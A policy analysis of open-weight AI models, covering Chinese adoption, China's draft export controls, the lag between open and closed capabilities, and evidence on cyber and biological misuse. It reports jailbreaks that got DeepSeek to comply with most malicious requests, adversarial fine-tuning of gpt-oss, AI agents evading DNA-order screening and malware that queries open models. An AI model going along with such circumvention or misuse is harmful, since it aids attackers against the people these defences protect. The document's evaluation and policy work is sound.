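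Scientists also favor Chinese models. Among research papers that used a single family of models, Chinese models made up 60.5% of open-weight use, according to *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Google's Gemma appeared in 1.9% of the papers and OpenAI's GPT-OSS in 0.7%.

Estimates of paid use on OpenRouter vary more because they cover different dates and sets of models. Lambert and Brand found that the Chinese share of use among each month's ten most used open models rose from 2.8% to 72.7% in the 14 months to January 2026. An article in Lawfare put Chinese open-weight models at roughly 61% of usage among the platform's top models in 2026, up from under 2% in late 2024. Forkast reported 46.4% for Chinese models and 35.7% for American ones. All of these estimates cover a single marketplace that carries a small part of the world's AI traffic.

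Download counts are a rough guide to influence. An automated test that fetches the same small model every night adds hundreds of downloads a year, while a bank that downloads a large model once and uses it to serve a million customers adds one. In Lambert and Brand's data, models with fewer than 10 billion weights account for about three-quarters of downloads. In February 2026, six small Qwen models had about as many downloads as all the models from six rival developers, including OpenAI, Nvidia and Moonshot. When Lambert and Brand compared models only with others of similar size, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super had roughly 17 to 20 times the downloads expected for their class. American companies can still attract users to a large open model when they publish a good one.

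China gained this lead while American companies were free to publish their weights, so legal restrictions cannot explain why so few did. Takshashila Institution's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026) points to their business model, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to their best systems and must control the weights to do so. Meta had been the main exception, but it released few models after April 2025, and Lambert's *8 plots that explain the state of open models*, in Interconnects, dates the end of its Llama family to that year.

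Chinese companies had different incentives. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that a start-up that publishes a strong model attracts investors and recruits, and that Alibaba hopes people who build on Qwen will also rent its cloud computers. American controls on chip exports also leave Chinese companies short of computing power, so they struggle to serve many users while training their next model. Releasing a model openly lets other people supply the computers to run it. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, likewise describe Beijing's support for open weights as a deliberate response to China's shortage of computing power. According to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*, the state played a substantial role but did not determine the outcome by itself.

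This history weakens the claim that restriction would cause the United States to lose its lead in open models, because it has already lost that lead without any restriction. A ban would still make recovery harder by blocking GPT-OSS, Nemotron and their successors, if they exceeded the threshold, and by discouraging investors from backing American open-model start-ups. But leaving open models unrestricted would do little by itself to bring American companies back to releasing them, because most keep their models closed for commercial reasons.

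### Does influence follow use?

The third step, from use to influence and revenue, has the least evidence behind it. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, makes the fullest case for it by comparing open models with Huawei's telephone-network equipment. Cheap state credit helped developing countries buy the equipment, which later proved very hard to replace. The American programme to remove Chinese equipment from rural networks began with $1.9 billion, grew to approved costs of $4.98 billion, and is still unfinished after six years. Huawei also gained a leading position in 5G patents.

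Sharma accepts that nobody can take back a downloaded model, but expects countries to become dependent on what surrounds it, such as chips and later versions. In 2025 Malaysia launched a "sovereign AI" service that ran DeepSeek on Huawei chips. DeepSeek has designed one model's number format to suit the next generation of Chinese chips, and eight Chinese chipmakers had DeepSeek's spring 2026 model running on their hardware the day it was released. Countries that want to keep up also need the next version, which only the developer can supply. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), written for a US congressional commission on China, describes a related feedback loop in which wide adoption speeds improvement, which brings more adoption.

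For now this dependence is shallow, as Sharma acknowledges. Engineers can move a Chinese model to American chips in days, and the main regional models in Southeast Asia deliberately use both American and Chinese base models. She suggests watching whether that mixing stops. If fine-tuned versions, software tools and trained engineers accumulate around Chinese models faster than users can switch, the comparison with Huawei will become much stronger.

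Open models have so far earned little revenue relative to their use. Fortune (2026) cites an analysis in which Anthropic handled about 12% of OpenRouter's tokens but received roughly half of customer spending there. Chinese companies do earn some revenue from releasing open models, and Moonshot's paid-service revenue has reportedly tripled since K3 came out. But the customers who spend the most still choose closed American models, and a restriction on open releases would not apply to that business.

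### Closed laboratories and large markets

Those payments support the most direct reply to the argument, that a country can lead in AI without publishing its best models. Anthropic and OpenAI have kept theirs closed and stayed ahead. Gordon reports that DeepSeek estimated its own lag at three to six months, and places its V4 model at about the level of American models released in February and March 2026. If a government cares mainly about who has the most capable system, for military or scientific reasons, open release looks unnecessary.

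The signatories of the July letter care more about how widely the technology spreads. The article in Lawfare adds that trying to keep a lead by denying rivals technology can backfire, since three years of American chip controls did not open a lasting gap. That claim is hard to judge because nobody knows how close Chinese companies would have come with unlimited chips. They are still short of computing power. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10^25 calculations, and none was thought to have reached 10^26 by October 2026.

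A country with a large market may also be able to make foreign developers follow its rules, which would undermine the first step of the argument. The usual example is the European Union, which has about 450 million consumers. Foreign companies often adopt its standards worldwide because that is easier than making separate products, a pattern known as the Brussels effect. The Decoder's *China eyes export curbs on its top AI models* expects the size of this market to secure Europe access to foreign models in most cases, but warns that AI could erode the skilled work that the EU's prosperity depends on.

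Such power depends on how the developer makes money. Moonshot wants contracts with large hosts and customers for its paid service, so a government that controls access to those customers can demand tests or documents in return. A developer that publishes a model file and sells nothing in the country has no reason to comply. A small country has less to offer even to Moonshot, and foreign companies may choose not to serve it.

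The United States could instead keep Chinese models out of its market to protect American open-model developers. In August, CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argued that Chinese models were displacing those developers as American companies adopted them. Brookings rejects this approach, comparing it with the heavy American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which it blames for higher prices, less choice and less innovation at home, and for speeding up China's dominance of markets elsewhere. Chinese carmakers might have won those markets anyway, but the tariffs did not stop them. Closing the American market to K3 would likewise leave it available to everyone else.

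### China's proposed export controls

The argument also assumes that foreign open models will remain available, but recent discussions in China have begun to cast doubt on this. According to The Decoder, an expert panel proposed in May 2026 that basic open-source tools should only have to be registered, advanced ones should undergo a security review, and the most sensitive models should stay unpublished or inside China. The Ministry of Commerce then discussed limits on foreign access with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. Webster writes that in a speech on 17 July, Xi Jinping called for China to encourage open source but also for stronger safeguards against loss of control.

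On 16 October the commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's list of controlled exports. ChinaTalk explains that a developer would need a licence to export the weights or private technical methods of a model that meets any one of these tests:

- it took at least 10^26 calculations to train;
- it has at least 2 trillion weights;
- it ranks among the world's top ten in a recognised evaluation of performance, usage, safety or efficiency.

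The size test matters most for now. Four Chinese models already exceed 2 trillion weights, including Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that Alibaba plans models of 5 to 10 trillion. The ranking test could also cover smaller models, because the draft does not name the rankings that count.

The draft is much milder than a ban on open release. In ITHome's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), the commerce ministry promised automatic licences for open-source releases and exempted anything already public, so sharing K3's published weights would stay legal. Selling access over the internet would need no licence either. A temporary duty to register exports took effect immediately, but ITHome's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* reported, citing the state broadcaster, that DeepSeek and MiniMax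 had registered and released their models within a week.

The ministry could stop granting even an automatic licence. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, takes the draft as a sign that Beijing wants to show it can shut off the supply. *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, an October analysis from CNAS, described a potential shift in China's long embrace of open models. The Standard's *China's new export curbs draw a line around its AI crown jewels* quoted a consultant who thought the leadership preferred to keep research at home and sell access abroad, as closed American labs already do. The same article reported that China expected to adopt the rules by the end of 2026. *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies*, a note posted on 3 December by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026), still treated them as a proposal.

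If Beijing did stop the release of its best models, an American ban on publishing would push fewer users to Chinese models, so the fear of losing ground to a rival would be a weaker argument against the ban. Users could keep running K3, but they would have no newer open model of that quality unless a developer in a third country published one. People worried about misuse would welcome both countries holding back their strongest weights, but those who want hospitals, universities and poorer countries to control their own AI would see a stronger reason for American companies to publish.

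## What is the case for slowing the spread of frontier models?

Supporters of restriction mostly accept that open models are cheap, useful and good for competition. They object to publishing the few most capable models, and their first argument is that a developer cannot monitor or withdraw a published model, or keep its safeguards in place. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models for dangerous abilities. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* described the risk of misuse from publishing a model with strong hacking abilities as "persistent and irreversible".

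A government that holds back a harmless model can allow its release later, and the public loses only some months of cheaper or better AI, but the release of a dangerous model cannot be undone. That is a good reason for caution while nobody knows what a new model can do. It is a much weaker reason once an equally capable model is already public, because holding back another one would protect hardly anyone.

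Developers might also be able to release open models without dangerous abilities. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) thinks a ban would be a big mistake. He wants the United States to develop open models that lack dangerous cyber and biological abilities and have safeguards that users cannot easily remove. Anthropic also considers some recent research on safer open models promising, including its own. If such methods worked reliably, publishing a model would be much less risky. For now, AISI thinks several methods together could meaningfully reduce the risk, but none guarantees safety.

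### From open research to open weights

The worry is older than today's models. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2016; journal version 2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that he knew of no earlier academic work directly on the subject. By openness he mainly meant publishing source code, algorithms and scientific ideas, and he thought its short-term effects were mostly good.

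His concern was the race to build very advanced AI. If every laboratory has the same algorithms, the leader is less far ahead. Suppose a new system works, but making it controllable takes another six months. A developer with a year's lead can do that work and still be first, but one with a two-month lead has to skip it or fall behind. If there are many competitors, at least one will probably skip it. A safety method that makes the system slower or weaker creates the same problem.

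Bostrom also suggested that attack might become permanently easier than defence in some field. If engineering a harmful microbe became cheap while protection stayed expensive, the chance of avoiding a release would fall with each additional group that had the technology. But he also saw a benefit in openness, which makes it less likely that one company or small group ends up controlling advanced AI. He did not firmly favour either side.

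The argument about racing applies only partly to published weights. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Scott Alexander of the blog Astral Codex Ten recalls that he and others objected to OpenAI's original plan to be open because they expected AI to consist of algorithms that could leak, allowing anyone who had them to run a frontier laboratory. But progress has depended on enormous amounts of computing, so people who download a model can use it but mostly cannot build its successor. The main worry about open weights has therefore shifted towards what people might do with the models they download.

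In a 2020 paper on AI misuse, Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe asked whether publishing AI research helps attackers or defenders more. Computer security researchers often publish the flaws they find so that the software's maker can send every user a fix. Shevlane and Dafoe argued that AI researchers had borrowed this habit without checking that it suited their field. Publication helps defenders if an adequate defence exists, and it does little harm if attackers would have found the same thing anyway, but neither condition always holds. No software update can stop people from trusting a familiar voice on the telephone, for example, so publishing a better way to clone voices may help fraudsters more than their victims.

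Elizabeth Seger and colleagues applied this reasoning to the models themselves in a 2023 paper, *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*. They agreed that open-source development had mostly done more good than harm. But they expected the risks of open-sourcing some near-future models to outweigh the benefits, and recommended that developers not publish those models, "at least not initially". They also looked for other ways to get the benefits of openness, such as giving outside researchers controlled access.

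### Why delay might help even if the model spreads

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner accepts the objection that someone else will soon publish an equally capable model, but she still thinks delay is worthwhile.

The cost of training the best model keeps rising, but the cost of matching any given level of ability falls quickly. Toner notes that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip a couple of years later. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, reports in *Open-weight models* that models on consumer hardware lagged the frontier by a year or less in 2025. A government that wanted to stop terrorists from ever getting a particular ability would therefore have to watch more and more people. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every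 year, until inspectors have to watch anyone with a large plot of land.

The Knight First Amendment Institute has published a similar objection: limiting the spread of nuclear weapons took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and it was enforceable only because the weapons depend on enriched uranium, a physical material that is scarce, unlike published model weights. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) adds that controlling who has AI becomes harder as the number of developers grows, and that such control also blocks beneficial uses.

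Toner still sees a role for governments. Society has warning between the day a closed model first shows a dangerous ability and the day anyone can download a model that has it, a period she calls an adaptation buffer. A country can use this time to train power grid operators, build the newest models into security software, and plan for recovery from a large attack. To defend against biological attacks, it can screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile masks, and improve disease monitoring. Toner presents these measures as a non-expert's sketch, and many of them don't involve AI.

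Toner sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. One is to delay wide access to the ability, which is why she values the present arrangement, in which open models arrive some months after closed ones. The other is to predict dangerous abilities earlier, to allow more time for preparation. Neither is certain to work, because defences may take too long or somebody may find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. She limits her argument to misuse by people and is less hopeful that adaptation would work against an AI system that escaped human control.

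Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview was close to a trial of this idea. In April 2026 it gave the model, which could find software flaws and write programs to exploit them, only to trusted defenders. They found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an Anthropic post by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026). In August the Chinese company Z.ai published GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that Fasano and colleagues consider similarly capable and poorly safeguarded. By their account, the defenders' head start lasted about four months.

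Four months is short because defenders must find a flaw, fix it and get the fix to users. In October, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) showed that GLM-5.3 could attack the Firefox browser after a fix was published but before it reached users. Some observers had already concluded that limits on access were pointless, as Uren (2026) argued in June in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*. That week, the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand jointly warned of how soon AI would transform cyber attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they said, as quoted in CyberScoop. Toner would answer that a few months are still worth using.

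### How long is the capability lag?

The capability lag sets the length of the buffer, and researchers get different answers depending on what they measure.

AISI tested hacking ability in two ways. The first test was a set of 70 short tasks, ranging from ones suited to someone like a data analyst to ones suited to a specialist with ten or more years of experience. Models had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model from five months earlier. The second test was a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released nearly seven months earlier.

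AISI's overall estimate was therefore four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. AISI gives less weight to the network result because it has fewer such tests and its simulated networks have no active defenders. It also did little to optimize the open models' performance, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. But none of the open models had yet matched Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models from April 2026 that made some of the largest advances in hacking AISI had recorded. AISI cautioned that its estimate could not show how long open models would take to repeat those advances.

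By October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* had placed GLM-5.3 at the level closed models reached six to seven months earlier, based on Epoch AI's cyber index. The index combines about fifteen benchmarks that mostly test whether a model can construct a working attack. GLM-5.3 was released in August, so closed models reached its level in January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. GLM-5.3 can probably do the same kind of work as Mythos Preview, but not as well, and Anthropic's figure of four months may understate the lead that its defenders had.

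Epoch AI estimated that open models lagged the leading models in general ability by an average of four months in the first five months of 2026, compared with three months from January 2023 to October 2025. For each day, its researchers took the best open model available and looked for the most recent leading model that was not significantly better. They used a generous test, which counted the open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of repeated resamplings of the benchmark scores. When they required the open model to have a higher score outright, the lag grew to six months.

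Epoch AI gives two reasons why the lag between open and closed models may be longer than six months. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers train harder for the public ones. Closed laboratories also keep some of their strongest models unreleased, and the measurement leaves these out. Counting them would make the lag longer, but an unreleased model gives society more time to prepare only if the laboratory lets defenders use it or tells them what it can do.

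The lag also depends on the ability. Kimi K3 came close to the leading American models in general use, but in a joint British and American evaluation reported by The Decoder, it trailed them by a wide margin on offensive hacking, although it beat GLM-5.2. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found the reverse pattern in GLM-5.2. Its overall ability matched a closed model from December 2025, while its hacking ability matched one from February 2026. A single figure for the lag could therefore mislead a government worried about one particular danger. These measurements include no comparable figures for biology, and AISI warns against applying its hacking results to other fields.

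When an open model catches up, it may also be much cheaper to run. AISI estimated that one long run in its simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though V4-Pro made less progress. An attacker can afford more attempts at a lower price, so the model does not have to succeed every time.

### What a delay gains: a worked example

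Suppose a closed model shows a dangerous new ability, and defenders learn of it at once but need ten months to prepare. If the first open model with the same ability appears after six months, the public is exposed for four months. If the defences are ready before the open model appears, there is no exposure. The numbers are invented, but a six-month lag is within the range that AISI and Epoch AI measured.

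| Situation | First open model | Defences ready | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | Month 6 | Month 10 | 4 months |
| A rule delays release by 3 months | Month 9 | Month 10 | 1 month |
| Same rule, but a foreign developer publishes in month 7 | Month 7 | Month 10 | 3 months |
| No rule, but defenders finish 3 months sooner | Month 6 | Month 7 | 1 month |

A three-month delay cuts the four-month exposure to one month if everyone observes it, but only to three months if a foreign developer publishes in month 7. The strongest open models now come from Chinese companies, and if one of them was going to publish in month 6 anyway, an American rule would not reduce the exposure at all. A delay that both the United States and China enforced would work much better. Speeding up the defences by three months helps as much as a delay that everyone observes, and it works no matter who publishes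 first.

The value of delay also depends on how long defenders need to prepare. If they need only five months, they finish before the open model arrives, so a three-month delay keeps the model from the public with no gain in safety. If they need five years, the same delay reduces the exposure from 54 months to 51, which helps but doesn't solve the problem. Delay improves safety most when defenders are nearly ready as the model arrives.

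In practice, defences improve gradually and attackers need time to learn a new tool, so exposure would not begin or end on a single day. The calculation also assumes that delaying the open model does not delay defenders. But a hospital that can only run models on its own machines may be unable to start preparing until an open one is released. A three-month delay would then move its defences from month 10 to month 13, and it would still be exposed for four months.

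### Do defenders need equal access?

The companies that signed the July 2026 industry letter make a point like the hospital's, that defenders need tools as capable as their attackers'. Their best example is Hugging Face, which used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more.

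Restricting access to closed models also leaves out many defenders. Epoch AI pointed out that in the summer of 2026, only customers approved by OpenAI and Anthropic could use the strongest hacking abilities. A large bank might get approval while a small software project it depends on does not. Open release would give the bank, the project and attackers the same access.

Amodei gave the opposing view in his post for Anthropic on 27 July 2026. He said that the company had never advocated a ban on open models, and that keeping legitimate American businesses from using Chinese ones would do nothing against misuse because criminals and terrorists are unlikely to be among those businesses. His greater fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI, and he thinks that danger is the same whether or not the model is open. He asked instead for tighter controls on chips, action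 against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

Amodei's doubts about equal access are strongest for biology. He worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials. Defending against it would take years even in the best case, he argues, citing Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up Covid-19 vaccines. A defender with the same model might design a vaccine as quickly as the attacker designs a virus, but would still have to test it, manufacture it and get it to hundreds of millions of people.

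Critics have reason to examine Anthropic's motives, because it sells closed models. Axios reported that the White House adviser David Sacks was among those who accused it of using safety to protect its business. Amodei acknowledged that a ban would shield American AI companies from competition but said this had never been his goal. Astral Codex Ten also notes that Anthropic supports open models "that don't have dangerous capabilities", while the industry expected open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. If that expectation is right, a company could oppose a general ban on open models while objecting to each of the best ones.

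Alexander himself would wait before seeking restrictions. He expects early harm to be limited and thinks governments act only after something has gone wrong, so a modest disaster would bring restrictions that nobody could win beforehand. He notes that the median non-state biological attack listed on Wikipedia killed no one, and he expects AI to make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. He concedes that attacks are so rare, and AI improves so fast, that the first disaster may be a large one.

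Waiting for the first AI-assisted attack before banning open releases is risky because a ban would stop later releases but would not remove the models that people had already downloaded. Waiting is safe only if those models cannot do much more damage than the first attack did, or if defences can catch up with them.

Researchers could settle part of this disagreement with evidence. In cybersecurity, they could compare how long most users take to install a fix with how long an attacker with an open model needs to exploit the flaw. They could also check whether organisations outside the closed companies' access programmes suffer fewer successful attacks after a strong open model appears. If users usually install fixes first, and those organisations become safer, the case for equal access is good. Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI expects the opposite, and told The Next Web that a ransomware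 gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital cannot.

In biology, the case for slowing the spread of models depends on how much a model helps untrained people with the laboratory work, and on whether defenders can block an attack at some other point, such as by screening orders for synthetic DNA. If the model helps little, or screening catches most attempts, Amodei's fear is much less convincing. Otherwise, open release would help attackers long before it helped anyone else.

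Amodei wants rigorous testing before release to settle these questions. Such tests can measure what a model would let an attacker do, but they reveal little about how quickly hospitals update their computers or factories produce vaccines. A government deciding how long to delay a model would need evidence on both the threat and the speed of these defenses.

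## How much danger do open weights add to cyber and biological attacks?

A test can measure a model's marginal risk only if it compares what an attacker could do with the model to what they could do without it. Most warnings in the early debate about open models did not include this comparison.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes a six-step method for assessing how much danger open weights add, adapted from the way computer security experts analyse threats. Some of the researchers worked for Meta, Hugging Face and other organisations that publish or host open models, but critics of openness can use the method just as well.

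1. Name the threat, including who the attackers are, what resources they have and how they would use the model. A lone criminal needs different help from a state agency.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that exist already, such as spam filters or controls on buying dangerous materials.
4. Show what open models add to that risk, such as help that people cannot get elsewhere or attacks that get past existing defences.
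5. Work out how easily defenders could respond, perhaps by using open models themselves.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties, for example about how fast models will improve or become cheaper.

The result depends heavily on the comparison chosen at step 4. A model may add a lot of risk compared with a web search but almost none compared with a closed model that has unreliable safeguards. Two people who agree on all the facts can therefore report different marginal risks.

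Kapoor and colleagues applied the six steps to seven studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found only the one on images of child abuse complete. In a 2023 paper, Gopal and colleagues argued that open models could help untrained people obtain pandemic viruses. They described the threat clearly but did not compare the model's help with what is on the internet, or offer evidence that a closed model's safeguards would have held. Another 2023 paper, by Elizabeth Seger and colleagues, recommended holding back some future models, but it described AI-written malware only in broad terms and identified no particular attacker. A study with such gaps is not necessarily wrong, as Kapoor and colleagues say, but it cannot show by itself that open models increase the risk or that the risk is small.

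They also worked through their own example, using AI to find software flaws, and judged the marginal risk to be low. Attackers already had free tools for this, and when they gave ChatGPT and Meta's open Llama 2 the same faulty code, both models found the flaw. But the researchers assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, and that better models would not upset the balance between attack and defence. These assumptions look less safe now that GLM-5.3 can attack Firefox before a published fix reaches its users.

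The method leaves out the benefits of a release, dangers nobody has thought of, and scenarios in which an AI system takes control. Developers also use it less than they could. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with what is already available.

### OpenAI's worst-case study

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models in several years. Developers of open models had usually estimated the risk of misuse by counting how often a model refuses harmful requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) objected in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that this tests the model as released, whereas a determined attacker will modify it. They therefore trained the larger gpt-oss model further to make it as good as possible at biology and hacking,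 assuming an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. OpenAI did not release the modified model.

OpenAI compared the modified gpt-oss with its own closed model, o3, and with three open models, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3. The biology tests covered finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, practical knowledge that scientists usually learn from colleagues, and questions about planning an attack. On OpenAI's own tests, the modified gpt-oss beat o3 on one, by a single point, and lost on the rest. On tests that the non-profit SecureBio helped to run, it did about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a web browser. It was generally the strongest of the open models, though on most tests another one came close. It was worse than human experts at finding errors in protocols.

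The extra training barely improved gpt-oss's hacking. Without hints, neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any of five simulated network attacks. On puzzles from professional hacking competitions, the researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each puzzle to solve three-quarters of them. An attacker can make that many attempts against a copy of the software on a private machine, but on a live system the failures would probably set off an alarm.

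OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level, which in biology means that a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI's safety group concluded that the modified gpt-oss did not reach that level either, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Wallace and colleagues judged that the release added little risk.

OpenAI's estimate could be too high or too low. OpenAI did not give the rival open models the same extra training, so those models may be more dangerous than they looked, and gpt-oss may have added even less danger than estimated. But OpenAI also had limited training data and used simple software around the model, so a better-prepared attacker might get more out of it. OpenAI also set the threshold and judged its own product. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, calls the comparison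 with existing models a "moving target" and criticises the lack of outside oversight. It adds that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks without presenting comparable evaluations.

A more recent release shows both kinds of test. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November by an American start-up, reports that its open model Beam refuses or deflects 88.9% of harmful requests before anyone modifies it. Reflection AI also compared Beam's risks with those of 12 other open models, and ran a small trial on planning a biological weapon, which found no statistically significant difference between Beam and Kimi K3. Kimi K3 is a sensible comparison because an attacker can already download it, but a small trial can easily miss a real difference. Even if Beam adds little risk beyond K3, the trial doesn't measure how much K3 added to what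 was available before it.

### Do models help novices do biology?

A model's test scores do not show what a person can do with its help. The largest trial of laboratory work comes from the research organisation Active Site. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports on 153 people with little laboratory experience, who were split at random into two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI, and the other 77 also had the best closed models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, everyone worked without human guidance on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was harmless, and the judges did not know who had used AI.

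Four participants with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%). The AI group did better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3%), but chance could plausibly explain that gap. Participants struggled to get correct genetic sequences from the models, and both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

The trial is weaker evidence of safety than it first appears, because few people in either group finished. The researchers planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The trial left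 out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to do.

Novices gained much more on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people difficult biology questions and design problems, with up to 13 hours for some of them. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (plausible range 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests that experts also took. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so a more skilful user could have got more from them. The participants knew which group they were in, and some had experience testing AI models, so the result may not apply to ordinary members of the public.

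Smaller trials mostly found no significant effect, according to a comparison in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026). One exception was a controlled trial in which people did 2.53 times as well with Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times as well with Claude Sonnet 4. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, finds that AI helps more with digital work than with physical laboratory work. It suggests that people with some university biology may benefit more than complete novices, because they ask better questions and notice bad answers. The review also reports that AI agents beat the median expert in tests of evading the checks that DNA suppliers make on orders. Those checks would be one of the main remaining defences if a model gave an attacker the right knowledge.

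Neither of the two main trials used an open model. Their results can still indicate what open models now offer, because the best open models have overtaken the closed models of mid-2025 in general ability, and users can switch off the safeguards much as Hong and colleagues did. This is an inference, since open models may lag closed ones by a different amount in biology than in general ability.

How much danger an open release adds also depends on how well closed models refuse harmful requests. In Zhang and colleagues' trial, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the safeguards. An attacker who can get the same answers from a closed model gains little from an open one of equal ability. If companies tighten the safeguards on their closed models, an equally capable open model adds more risk. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 already blocks fewer sensitive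 biology questions than American models do.

### Government tests of hacking ability

Researchers can test a model's hacking skills more directly than its biology skills, because they can let it attack a simulated network and see how far it gets. In July 2026, just before Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, a joint British and American evaluation found that the model was well behind the leading American models at hacking.

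The testers first used ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. K3 scored 32%, and GLM-5.2, until then the strongest open model at hacking, scored 24%. The most serious result on this benchmark is code execution, which lets an attacker take over the target. The best closed models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, and K3 on none, according to CAISI (2026). In the 32-step simulated network that AISI had already used on GLM-5.2, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models.

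K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Four closed models had done so before, the best in six or seven attempts out of ten. CAISI concluded that K3 can attack small, poorly defended company systems by itself once someone gives it a way in. The simulation had no defenders, and its builders had deliberately left a route through, so the results are weak evidence of how K3 would perform against a well-run bank.

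The testers switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. The test scores therefore don't reflect the options of a criminal without approved access to the strongest closed models. That person must choose between a stronger model that may refuse or report the activity and a weaker one that does neither. In that case, K3's marginal risk is its advantage over GLM-5.2 and over whatever help a closed model still gives with its safeguards on. The increase from 11 to 17 measures part of that risk.

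Other government tests measured how often models complied with malicious requests. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* reports that in CAISI's 2025 evaluation, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used common tricks to get past its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* adds that one DeepSeek model agreed to every request for help with hacking and online scams. Openness alone doesn't explain this weakness, because OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose weights are also public, resisted attempts to hijack it at least as well as every DeepSeek model.

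### Attacks on record

Criminals and spies have used open models. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team reported that attackers had emailed a malicious program, LAMEHUG, to government officials. The program sent requests to Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model from Alibaba, and used the replies as commands for collecting files from the infected computer. The Ukrainian team linked it, with moderate confidence, to the Russian military hackers known as APT28. A programmer could have written such commands in advance, so the model probably added little. The program reached Qwen through Hugging Face's online service, so Hugging Face could have cut off its access.

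A month later the security company ESET announced that it had found PromptLock, ransomware that used the smaller gpt-oss model. It turned out to be a prototype built by researchers at New York University, which showed that ransomware could work this way but was not a criminal attack.

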